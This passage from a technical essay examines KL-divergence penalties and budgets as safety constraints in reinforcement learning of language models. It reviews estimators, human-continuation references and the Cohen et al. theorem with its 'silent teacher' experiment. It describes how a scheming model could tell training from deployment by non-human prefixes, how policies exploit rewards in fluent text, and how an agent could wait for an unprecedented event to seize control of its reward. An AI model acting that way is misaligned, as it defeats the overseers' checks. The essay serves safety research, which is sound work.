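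One response, which *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) proposes, is to first train the teacher on the student's prefixes, rewarding it when it reaches a correct answer from them. This should make it a better guide to mathematics. But in a naturalness penalty, the reference is useful because it represents trusted behaviour, and rewarding it for success moves it away from that behaviour.

### Carrying the cost forward

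If the problem is that later steps ignore what the prefix cost, the penalty can keep a running total. With a limit of 12 nats of KL divergence, the spreadsheet agent would have 2 nats left after starting its script. It could still finish the script, because continuing as the reference would costs nothing. But it couldn't make a second turn of the same size. (*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* argues that even KL regularization to a trusted policy becomes unreliable for advanced agents when the reference is a Bayesian predictor.)

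Penalties from later steps can also count against the step that led to them. Jiang and colleagues show that training on the KL divergence of whole sequences does this automatically. It adjusts each step using the log-ratios of that step and all later ones, whereas standard distillation methods use only the step's own log-ratio.

For example, suppose the reference gives equal probability to continuing the script and stopping at each of 50 later points, so that continuing through all of them adds about 35 nats of surprisal. The sequence-level method counts 45 nats against the decision to start the script, and the per-token method counts 10. If the reference gave continuing a probability of 1 at every point, the two methods would give the same answer.

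A more drastic remedy is to score each step given only the original prompt, without the prefix. Almost nobody who is asked to tidy a spreadsheet writes any line of that script, so every line would score about 10 nats instead of 0.01, and the mean would rise from 0.02 to 10 nats. The total would be about 10,000 nats, but it would count the same departure a thousand times.

Good steps also depend on the prefix, which makes them hard to score from the prompt alone. If an agent lists the files in a folder and then opens "budget_final_v7", the step is obvious, but no one could have predicted the file name from the prompt. The scorer would have to compare kinds of action, such as "sends data to an outside server", instead of exact text. Detecting an event that occurs once in 22,000 would also take tens of thousands of runs of the reference.

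A compromise is to edit the prefix before the reference continues it. This helped in two tasks where the mistakes existed only in the text. In Sinha and colleagues' number task, removing the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning. In the ledger task, Serval stated the last correct count before every message, which corrected the counter within two steps in all 20 runs.

An agent's mistakes may also have changed its environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a table, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. They edited the agent's history and let another model take over. When they left the mistake in the history and added a note giving the correct value, the new model got 66% of its next few entries right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content.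 When they rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the correct value, but left the table unchanged, accuracy fell from 50% to 44%. The two edits also differed in position and wording, so their difference in truthfulness may not explain the whole gap.

The experiment measured recovery rather than naturalness, but its lesson probably applies to scoring too. A reference given a cleaned-up history assigns probabilities for a situation the agent isn't in. Leaving the strange step in place and labelling it as a mistake seems a better way to find out what a sensible agent would do next.

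### Human continuations as the reference

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed having people take over partway through an AI's work and continue it as effectively and safely as possible. A model learns to imitate these continuations, and a KL penalty then discourages the policy from departing from that model. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, explains the method in detail.

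Someone who took over the spreadsheet agent's script would almost certainly delete it. Suppose the rest of the script has four handover points, and at each one a person would continue writing it one time in 100. Each continuation then adds a penalty of 4.6 nats, which raises the policy's total from 10 nats to 28. The penalty still depends on the prefix, but it is now based on what a careful person would do in that situation rather than on what text usually comes next.

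The post's main concern is a scheming AI, one that behaves well in training to pursue other goals later. Suppose such an AI learns to imitate complete human answers. When it later generates an answer by itself, it will make small mistakes that no human would. It can notice them, conclude that it is no longer in training and do whatever it likes. If this AI were the reference model for a KL penalty, it might recognize the policy's text as written by an AI and assign a high probability to a disastrous next step, so the penalty would encourage the behaviour it was supposed to prevent.

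In theory, the solution is to train a separate model for each word of the answer. People write the first word, and a model learns to imitate them. People then write a second word to follow each first word chosen by that model, a second model learns to imitate them, and so on. Each model trains on the same kind of prefix it will be given in use, but training one model per word would be far too slow for long answers.

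The practical version first trains a model on complete human answers. The model then answers new tasks, and software splits its answers into chunks of a fixed word length. A person continues from the end of each chunk by writing the next one, and the model trains on what they wrote. The process repeats with the improved model. The model can no longer infer from an AI-written prefix that training is over, because many training examples begin with one. The chunks have to be short enough that the model can't confidently tell from a single chunk whether a human wrote it. The post suggests about 200 words for systems like current language models, and estimates that this would cost less than ten times as much as an ordinary human answer.

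Using the model as a reference for reinforcement learning is harder. The policy isn't trained to write like a human, so its text becomes recognizably non-human sooner. The chunks may have to be much shorter, which means more work for people.

A commenter objected that the method was the same as DAgger, since it trains on an expert's corrections in situations that the learner reaches by itself. Greenblatt's collaborators agreed that it was a slight modification of DAgger and edited the post to say so. The commenter attributed the danger to ordinary distribution shift, but the collaborators thought a catastrophe requires both an unfamiliar prefix and an AI that is waiting for one. The commenter also pointed out that longer chunks of human continuation give stronger guarantees that the model matches the expert, but make it easier to tell human text from the model's own.

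More objections came up in the comments on *Unexploitable search*, a post about tasks with many correct solutions, where a misaligned AI could always choose ones that serve a hidden aim. According to the post, rewarding randomness is a poor defence because an AI can randomize its variable names and leave the harmful part of its code unchanged. Greenblatt suggested the human-continuation penalty instead, arguing that exploiting such a task probably requires actions highly unusual for a human.

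A co-author of the post replied that a KL penalty also works on individual actions, so it should share the weakness. Greenblatt answered that the penalty was no more vulnerable than the game proposed in the post. The co-author then realized that they had assumed the reference was an ordinary base model. Greenblatt was wary of using a base model because it might be scheming or much less capable than a person.

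The original objection still partly holds. Where people have no preference between two options, human continuations will split evenly, so a slight lean towards one, like the earlier 55% lean, would still incur only a very small penalty.

For AI systems doing advanced research, the author also didn't want to assume a steady supply of sufficiently skilled people, and thought the penalty would hold a system back once it passed human ability. The write-up of Greenblatt's proposal concedes much of this, saying that imitation can't discover new ways of reasoning and that reinforcement learning may be necessary for high performance. It suggests that people could use AI assistants to write better continuations, at the risk of passing on the assistants' faults. A penalty also allows some superhuman work, since a policy can depart from human behaviour when the reward is large enough.

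The author also asked how long it would take to train away a bad start, such as a program that imports an insecure software package in its first few lines. Someone who takes over on line 50 may not know that the package is insecure. They would probably keep using it, as programmers do with existing code, and the reference would be trained to rate its use as normal. The policy would receive a single penalty for the import, whose size the human reference sets for that line, and every later line that relied on the package would look natural.

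## What the penalties used in language-model training measure

A KL penalty on whole responses can penalize an early choice for the later departures it leads to, but several common ways of estimating and applying the penalty ignore later steps.

### Two estimates and two places to put them

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, software gives each one a reward score, and an update changes the model's weights to make the better responses more probable. The update follows the gradient of a loss, a quantity that training is meant to reduce. Engineers can subtract the KL penalty from each response's reward before the update, as Ziegler and colleagues did, or add it to the loss as a separate term. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a DeepSeek algorithm now widely used to train reasoning models, adds it to the loss.

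Either way, the software needs an estimate at each token. Let r be the reference's probability for the token that the policy chose, divided by the policy's own probability for it. The two estimates that *A Comedy of Estimators* compares are

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 is the log-ratio from the earlier examples. K3 adds r − 1, which averages zero over the policy's choices, so both estimates have the same average. K3 is never negative and is usually less noisy, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes it as the most common choice. For the agent that opens with a shell command half the time, when the reference does so 1% of the time, K1 is 3.91 nats for a command and −0.68 for a search. K3 is 2.93 for a command and 0.30 for a search, and both estimates average 1.61.

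K3 can be misleadingly low when a policy has almost stopped choosing an option. Suppose the purchasing policy orders from the conglomerate's rival once in a million orders. At nearly every order, K1 is 0.693 nats and K3 is 0.193. The other 0.5 in K3's average comes from the rare orders from the rival, when K3 jumps to about 500,000. Over a run of 1,000 orders, K3 will therefore almost always total about 193 nats instead of about 693.

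### What each placement leaves out

Two estimates with the same average can still push the policy in different directions. If dₜ is the estimate at token t and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, the gradient of the KL divergence over whole responses is

E_π [∇d₁ + … + ∇dₙ] + E_π [(d₁ + … + dₙ) × ∇log π(y)]

The first part describes how the estimates change while the text stays fixed, and a penalty in the loss supplies only this part. The second part describes how the policy's choice of text changes, and a penalty in the reward supplies it by making responses with a high total less probable.

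The correct gradient generally needs both parts. K1 is an exception because a policy can make some tokens more probable only by making others less probable, so the first part averages to zero. K1 in the reward is therefore the only one of the four combinations that gives the correct gradient on average. K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average and only adds noise to the gradient.

Including K3 in the loss follows, on average, the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(ρ ‖ π), at each token, given prefixes that the policy wrote. This is a different quantity from the one K3 estimates. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call this effect incidental. It comes entirely from the r − 1 term, which K3 includes to reduce noise. Doubling that term would leave the average estimate unchanged but double the average gradient.

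The direction of the KL divergence matters for naturalness because forward KL mainly penalizes a policy for dropping things the reference would do. Suppose a policy takes one strange action half the time and otherwise copies the reference. The usual KL divergence is 4.3 nats if the reference takes that action once in 22,000 runs, and 9.7 nats if it does so once in a billion. The forward KL is about 0.69 nats in both cases, however strange the action is.

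Like standard distillation methods, K3 in the loss leaves out the later effects of each choice, so it constrains steps rather than trajectories. Tang and Munos found losses of this kind in popular open-source libraries and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. K1 in the reward constrains trajectories. If the agent opens with a shell command and then deletes a log file, the penalty for the deletion also counts against the command.

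### Effects on training

*A Comedy of Estimators* tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1.

| Placement | What it reduces on average | Accounts for later steps? | Training result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL of the whole response | Yes | Stable, with the higher accuracy |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | No | Unstable at several strengths |
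| K3 in the reward | KL of the whole response minus the forward KL of each token | Yes, but the second term works against the penalty | Partial or complete collapse at every strength |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL of each token | No | Stable, with lower accuracy |

At a strength of 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average of 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology for Qwen. These are relative improvements, not percentage points. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on the sciences. Adding either estimate to both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient, and in another test on Qwen these versions beat K3 in the loss too. The reason for the better accuracy is unclear, and neither the policies' measured entropy nor their forward KL from the reference explained it.

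Stronger penalties consistently lowered accuracy. But when training used responses from versions of the model several updates old, even a strength of 0.005 prevented instability, with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, reach the opposite conclusion about scale, arguing that penalties on whole sequences don't help when reasoning is long and rewards are reliable, and that the penalty should apply to each token in the loss. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, a method with a sequence-level penalty, averaged 10.6% on seven datasets. Ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2%, and GRPO with a slowly moving reference, which WARP also uses, averaged 34.8%. WARP differs from GRPO in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

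Noise may explain part of the disagreement. If the log-ratio at each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the total has a standard deviation of about 3 nats over 1,000 tokens and 10 over 10,000. The main experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators* limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which favours the sequence-level method, although that method also did better in a test with a limit of 4,096. Both papers evaluate penalties by accuracy, and a penalty that helps a model learn mathematics may still be poor at preventing unnatural plans.

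### Sums, averages and length

A summed penalty with a fixed coefficient grows with the length of the response, whereas an averaged one does not. With a coefficient of 0.05 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the penalties would be:

| Departure from the reference | Length in tokens | Total KL | Summed penalty | Averaged penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight change of style, 0.01 nats per token | 200 | 2 nats | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
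| Slight change of style, 0.01 nats per token | 20,000 | 200 nats | 10 | 0.0005 |
| One rare decision, 10 nats | 200 | 10 nats | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| One rare decision, 10 nats | 20,000 | 10 nats | 0.5 | 0.000025 |
| Gibberish, 10 nats per token | 200 | 2,000 nats | 100 | 0.5 |
| Gibberish, 10 nats per token | 20,000 | 200,000 nats | 10,000 | 0.5 |

The summed penalty falls heavily on long reasoning. A correct answer of 20,000 tokens would score 5 points lower than an equally correct one of 10,000, just because of its slight change of style. An engineer could fix this by lowering the coefficient to 0.0005, which would reduce the longer answer's style penalty to 0.1. But the penalty for the rare decision would then be only 0.005. A summed penalty weak enough to permit long answers may therefore do little to prevent a bad plan.

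*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) trains a small model to answer questions in languages such as Thai and Korean from English documents, and its penalty is a true average, the mean KL per token from a larger model. GRPO also divides the penalty by response length, but in its usual form it divides the reward term by the same number. Each token in a long response therefore gets less weight, but the balance between reward and penalty within that response doesn't change.

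### Limits on each update

Most of these algorithms also limit how far a single update can move the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is older but still common, divides each token's new probability by its probability under the version that generated the response. It removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. This limit is separate from the penalty for diverging from a reference model. Brown and colleagues describe a form of PPO with two KL terms, one for the base policy and another for the previous version.

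A limit on each update doesn't measure naturalness, because it compares the policy with its previous version, which also changes at every update. If an action's probability starts at one in a million and rises by 20% at every update, it passes 50% after 72 updates without any single update exceeding the limit.

A limit applied to whole responses also measures how much the policy has changed, rather than how natural the text is. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, divides a response's new probability by its old one and takes the nth root, where n is the number of tokens. It then excludes responses whose ratio is too far from 1. In a response of 1,000 tokens, making one token 1,000 times as probable raises this ratio by only 0.7%. Gibberish and ordinary text both have a ratio of 1 if their probabilities haven't changed. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*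 (2025) found that GSPO learned about equally well without using the ratio to weight responses, so its benefit probably comes from the limit.

A KL penalty may only limit how far a policy moves from the version that generated its training data. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models from scratch, with no trusted reference, and applies this kind of penalty to the GRPO policy it uses for comparison. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when rewards were sparse, so the penalty improved stability although it had nothing to do with naturalness.

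The slowly moving reference that Zhang and Ba recommend falls between the two. Every ten steps, it replaces 1% of its weights with the policy's current ones. After 1,000 steps, about 37% of the reference still comes from the starting model. A habit the policy acquires early in training gradually becomes part of the reference, so the penalty for it shrinks.

### Current practice

Open-model developers publish the most detail about their training, and they disagree on whether to keep the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a penalty in the loss for diverging from a fixed reference. It multiplies K3 by the ratio of the policy's current probability to its earlier one, which restores the usual direction of KL at each token but still ignores effects on later tokens. Different domains benefited from different penalty strengths, and in mathematics a weak penalty or none could give better results.

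*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains specialist models with GRPO, using settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek models, so this training probably kept some penalty. The final stage replaces reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists, so the specialists become the reference. If a specialist has learned to exploit its reward, the final model gets closer to the reference by exploiting it too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) made no further changes to the algorithms.

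Other projects have dropped the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) did so because its two graphics processors didn't have enough memory for both the policy and the reference. According to *A Comedy of Estimators*, the DAPO team, which developed a variant of GRPO, argued against the penalty partly to save memory and partly to let the model change more, and the training library Prime-RL appears to have removed its KL term. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists four papers from 2025 that report better performance without it. But Zhang and Ba needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights, and cite DeepSeek and Kimi as large projects that still use KL.

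Engineers have also simplified how they set the penalty's strength. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes a controller from 2019 that raised the coefficient when the measured KL was above a target and lowered it when the KL was below. The training library TRL has since deleted its version of this controller, and another library, open-instruct, uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05 in the loss.

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning still tends to find solutions close to the original model at first, because it works on responses that the policy already produces. But nothing then penalizes the policy for moving further away if doing so keeps earning reward.

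### Natural sentences, unnatural plans

Some people on alignment forums have argued that the KL penalty mostly works at the level of sentences. It stops a model from writing gibberish, but the model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to exploiting its reward.

The arithmetic above supports this view. Gibberish is penalized 200 times as heavily as one rare decision in a 200-token answer, and 20,000 times as heavily in a 20,000-token answer, whether the penalty is a sum or an average. A penalty can therefore be strong enough to rule out gibberish and still be negligible for a change of plan.

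In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about reasoning models. They divide a model's behaviour into attempting a solution and deciding whether to stop or try again. An attempt contributes hundreds of terms to a summed KL penalty, while the decision that follows contributes about one. They conclude that the penalty heavily constrains the attempts but leaves the decisions relatively free. In their arithmetic experiments, reinforcement learning improved the decisions more than the attempts. This fits their theory, but the reward alone could have produced the same pattern.

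Evidence also supports each half of the forum view. In *Distill Where the Student Goes*, training on reward alone sometimes made models answer in the wrong language, reducing language consistency by up to 27 percentage points. The averaged KL penalty prevented these drops. In the work on judge models described earlier, KL penalties at four strengths did not stop policies from exploiting the judge.

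KL can constrain plans, so the view is too strong if it means otherwise. Always choosing a plan that the reference would follow once in 22,000 runs adds about 10 nats of KL, however fluent the text is. With K1 in the reward and a coefficient of 0.2, the policy would lose 2 points, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. With the same coefficient, a 20,000-token answer would lose 40 points for a slight change of style, so this protection is practical mainly for short responses or for policies that otherwise stay very close to the reference.

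A direct test would need a task with a known exploit that the reference carries out in fluent text at a low but measurable rate. Researchers could train policies with each kind of penalty at many strengths and measure fluency and the rate of exploitation separately. If the forum view is right, the text should stay fluent and the exploit should become common over a wide range of strengths. If ignoring later steps is part of the problem, this range should be narrower with K1 in the reward than with a penalty on each token. Repeating the test with longer responses would show how much of the effect comes from length.

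## A total divergence budget and how it gets spent

A KL budget caps the total divergence over a whole trajectory, however large the reward. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2025) shows that such a cap can still fail because the reference is usually a model of trusted people rather than the people themselves.

### A trusted policy and a model of it

Let τ be the policy of people who can be trusted to avoid some bad outcome, β a model trained to imitate them, and π the policy in training. A budget limits KL(π ‖ β), but safety depends on KL(π ‖ τ). Training β reduces KL(τ ‖ β), which averages over what the people do.

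Suppose the people (τ) never delete a log file, and the model (β) gives deletion a probability of one in 1,000. The people's divergence from the model is 0.001 nats. A policy (π) that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes deletes a log file and they never do. The first proposition in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* is that KL(π ‖ β) and KL(τ ‖ β) can both be arbitrarily small while KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite.

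The gap also matters when no action has zero probability. If the people would delete the file once in a billion runs, a policy that always deletes it is 20.7 nats from the people but only 6.9 nats from the model. A budget of 10 nats would rule out this policy if engineers could measure divergence from the people, but allows it when they measure from the model.

A careful imitator will make errors like this in unfamiliar situations. It can't reliably predict what the people it imitates would do there, so it has to assign some probability to several possibilities. Reinforcement learning can then favor whichever of them earns the most reward.

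### A near-optimal policy at a small cost

This argument has been made precise for an idealized learner called Solomonoff induction. The learner considers every program that could predict a sequence of actions and observations, and gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs start with more weight. As the sequence continues, programs that predict it well gain weight and the others lose it. The learner's own prediction, ξ, is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. After the learner has observed people's actions for a while, ξ is a Bayesian imitation of those people. No computer can run this learner exactly, but it is a standard model of careful, open-minded prediction.

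An agent then takes over from the people and tries to maximize a utility function U, using ξ to predict how its environment will respond. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and h the history so far. Theorem 1 states that for any value v below the best the agent could achieve, there is a policy π with an expected utility above v and

KL(π ‖ ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d bits

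K is again the length of the shortest program for the thing in brackets. The constant d covers the code for a search through possible plans, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The KL divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions, whatever observations arrive. (The published formula also divides the right-hand side by log 2, which only makes the limit looser.)

The limit doesn't depend on how long the agent will run, how much data the imitator learned from, or how safely the people behaved. It is smallest when E is easy to describe. A utility function that just adds up rewards also has a very short program. The third term is harder to judge, but any regularity in how well ξ predicted the history makes it smaller.

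A near-optimal policy is dangerous only if the reward is flawed. The researchers have in mind an agent that could permanently secure the highest possible reward by taking control of how people assign it and preventing them from interfering. If all near-optimal policies do this, a safe budget must be too small to allow any of them.

### A twin for every hypothesis

The proof begins with a program that searches for a policy whose expected utility exceeds v. This program can only estimate utilities multiplied by ξ(h), so its target must be on the same scale, which is why v × ξ(h) appears in the theorem.

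Every program that might be predicting the people's behaviour then has a twin. The twin makes the same predictions as the original until E happens, and afterwards predicts that the actions will come from the policy that the search finds. The twin's extra instructions take at most Δ bits, where Δ is the right-hand side of the theorem, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.

Until E happens, a twin and its original make identical predictions, so no amount of data about the people can change the ratio of their weights. When E does happen, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and they all predict the same policy, π. For any sequence of later actions a,

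ξ(a) ≥ 2^−Δ × π(a)

The log-ratio for every possible sequence is therefore at most Δ bits, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

If Δ were 30 bits, the twins would hold about a billionth of the total weight, and the agent could switch to the near-optimal policy with a total divergence of at most 30 bits, or 21 nats. Most of that divergence comes early, because once the agent has taken a few of the actions the twins predicted, the twins gain weight and ξ assigns more probability to the remaining actions, much as a reference continues a strange script after its first line.

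More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and it does so extremely slowly. Reaching step T is always unprecedented, and some enormous values of T, such as 10¹⁰⁰, are very easy to describe. The researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can therefore imitate people without using any of its divergence budget, wait for such an event, and then use the whole budget. The researchers compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous training datasets.

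The theorem doesn't show that a budget of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe, because a real program that searches for plans would probably take thousands of bits. It matters more for budgets that have to cover a long period of useful work. Allowing a slight change of style, at 0.01 nats per token, over a million tokens requires a total budget of about 14,000 bits, and that budget could also cover a switch of the same size.

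Total variation distance would be a worse constraint than KL divergence. Under a limit of 0.01, a policy could move 1% of its probability from ordinary trajectories to a plan that the people would never follow. The researchers prove that under such a limit, a reward-maximizing policy raises the probability only of optimal actions, even if the reference is a perfect model of the people. A finite KL divergence at least rules out anything the reference gives zero probability.

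### The silent teacher

To test whether real models have a similar weakness, the researchers used a version of the open language model Mixtral-8x7B trained only to predict text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and the agent wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment model rated the reply. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference for the teacher's lines.

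The researchers first penalized KL at each token with a fixed coefficient. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty made no difference. When they raised the coefficient enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything useful.

They then built the budget into the policy. Before each token, the network set the fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the software blended the network's probabilities with Mixtral's to reach that divergence if possible. The software then subtracted the token's log-ratio from the budget. During training, they slowly raised the budget from zero to a final value of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

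With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student also replied with nothing, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty replies leave room for more exchanges in 256 tokens, and each exchange earns a reward. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in even more. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but the teacher used almost all of it to make them more common, with moderate success.

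A large share of the divergence came from the first few replies. After a few silent turns, Mixtral assigned a higher probability to further silence, so the agent could stay silent while adding little divergence.

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
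| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but these differences are far larger than the margins of error, which are about 5 percentage points at most.

Ten nats corresponds to a rate of one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even that fraction of the conversations Mixtral learned from has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the 10-nat agent is more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data, even though it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

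This is an informed guess, since they didn't count such conversations. Mixtral's training text may also have included blank forms and broken transcripts. If so, some of its tolerance for silence could be an accurate prediction of poor data rather than a failure to imitate good data.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a reference can give a simple, unusual behaviour enough probability for an agent to exploit. The theorem also relies on near-optimal policies being simple because a short program can search for them. The experiment didn't test this step because silence, though it probably earned close to the highest reward available, would be simple whatever the reward. The researchers say that today's base models and training methods are too weak to show the full failure.

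### Why the total matters more than the average

The researchers then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the allowance per token. The proportion of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although the longer conversations should have looked more normal if the average divergence per token determined how strange the teacher seemed.

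A total divergence budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens and one of 10 nats over 256 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token, but only the agent with 20 nats had enough to establish silence firmly. Once silence is established, making the conversation longer just adds more silence.

The researchers therefore advise people who train language models to think about total KL divergence rather than KL per token. An allowance of 0.039 nats per token amounts to 10 nats over 256 tokens but 390 nats over 10,000, which would be enough for 39 separate changes of behaviour that each use 10 nats.

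Ordinary reinforcement learning also concentrates its changes in a minority of token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared reasoning models with the base models they came from. One training method left almost no divergence at more than 83% of token positions, and another at more than 98%. Average divergence was highest near the start of a response, although individual responses had large divergences scattered throughout.

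The first of these methods used no KL penalty, so this pattern can appear without a budget. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the accuracy gains, so concentrated divergence can be a sign of successful learning as well as exploitation.

Capping the total still didn't protect the student, because Mixtral gave silence too much probability. If real teachers stayed silent throughout one conversation in a billion, always staying silent would diverge from their behaviour by 20.7 nats, just over the larger budget. A smaller budget would have limited the damage but also left less room for useful learning.

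### An imitator that asks for help

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* addresses the problem by replacing the reference with an imitator designed to underestimate the probability of every action. The imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the people by current weight. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it.

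Suppose the only options are to delete a log file or keep it, and the three remaining hypotheses assign deletion probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0. The imitator deletes the file with probability 0 and keeps it with probability 0.8. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a person what to do.

A twin that predicts a dangerous action raises that action's probability when the imitator takes a weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions. Taking the minimum prevents this, because an extra hypothesis can then lower the probability but never raise it.

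The guarantee depends on the correct hypothesis staying in the set. If its starting weight is w and α is less than δ × w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the people do, so a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the people. No policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can do something the people would never do. The researchers call this principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

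The main cost is the need for human help. If the hypotheses disagree completely, every action has a probability of zero and the agent can only ask. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking falls over time, in the sense that the expected sum of its cubes over all steps is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of possible actions. With two actions, w at 0.001 and α at 0.00001, this comes to about 5 × 10¹⁹. The agent could ask on a tenth of its steps for more than 10²² steps without exceeding it. A finite sum of cubes doesn't even guarantee a finite number of questions.

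The imitator did much better than this in a small test. It learned to make restaurant recommendations for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Many steps required no recommendation, and the correct hypothesis was always among those it considered.

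Real people won't exactly match any hypothesis in a computer model. Engineers would also have to choose α without knowing w. The imitator takes too much computation to run on realistic problems, so nobody has tested it as a reference for a language model. The researchers suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. They also concede that any penalty for radically inhuman behaviour could limit a superhuman system.

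### Objections and later work

When Cohen introduced the imitator in a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the main dispute was over how many questions it would ask. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described a difficult case with N hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis differs from the rest, which all recommend the safe action. The imitator can't tell whether the lone dissenting hypothesis is the correct one, so it has to ask every time. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, the number of questions, N, equals 1/w.

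Cohen agreed that the imitator could do no better in this case, but thought it implausible. In practice, early observations would rule out large groups of wrong hypotheses at once, so the number of questions would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. After that, the number would depend on the ratio between the weight left on treacherous hypotheses, which predict people correctly until a chosen moment, and the weight on the correct hypothesis.

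They disagreed about how large that ratio could be. Christiano pointed out that if a model takes a trillion bits to specify, a treacherous one could easily be 100 bits shorter than the intended one, giving it 10³⁰ times the weight. Cohen expected treacherous models to be longer, because they must compute both what people would do and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines if it generates that subroutine as it runs. The twins in the proof of Theorem 1 are longer than their originals, as Cohen would expect, but they are only one kind of treacherous hypothesis.

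Some later methods don't need the Bayesian calculation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe with high probability, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that also have to earn a high reward. The agent asks a mentor for help in situations unlike any it has seen, and assumes that what it learned in one situation applies to similar ones. Both the number of questions and the agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are irreversible. But the upper bound on the average shortfall can fall very slowly. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, cutting that bound to a tenth takes 10²² times as many steps.

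Other work applies caution outside the reference. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a similar set of plausible hypotheses to limit the probability that an action causes harm. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to underestimate uncertain rewards. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, but those trained with the pessimistic one did better without it, and the best of them were far enough from the reference that a tight KL budget would have excluded them.

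The theorem concerns reinforcement learning, not imitation alone. If the twins held only their guaranteed share of the weight, sampling from ξ would follow them only about once in 2^Δ runs. A reward-maximizing agent, however, can follow them every time. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects several arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would threaten human survival.

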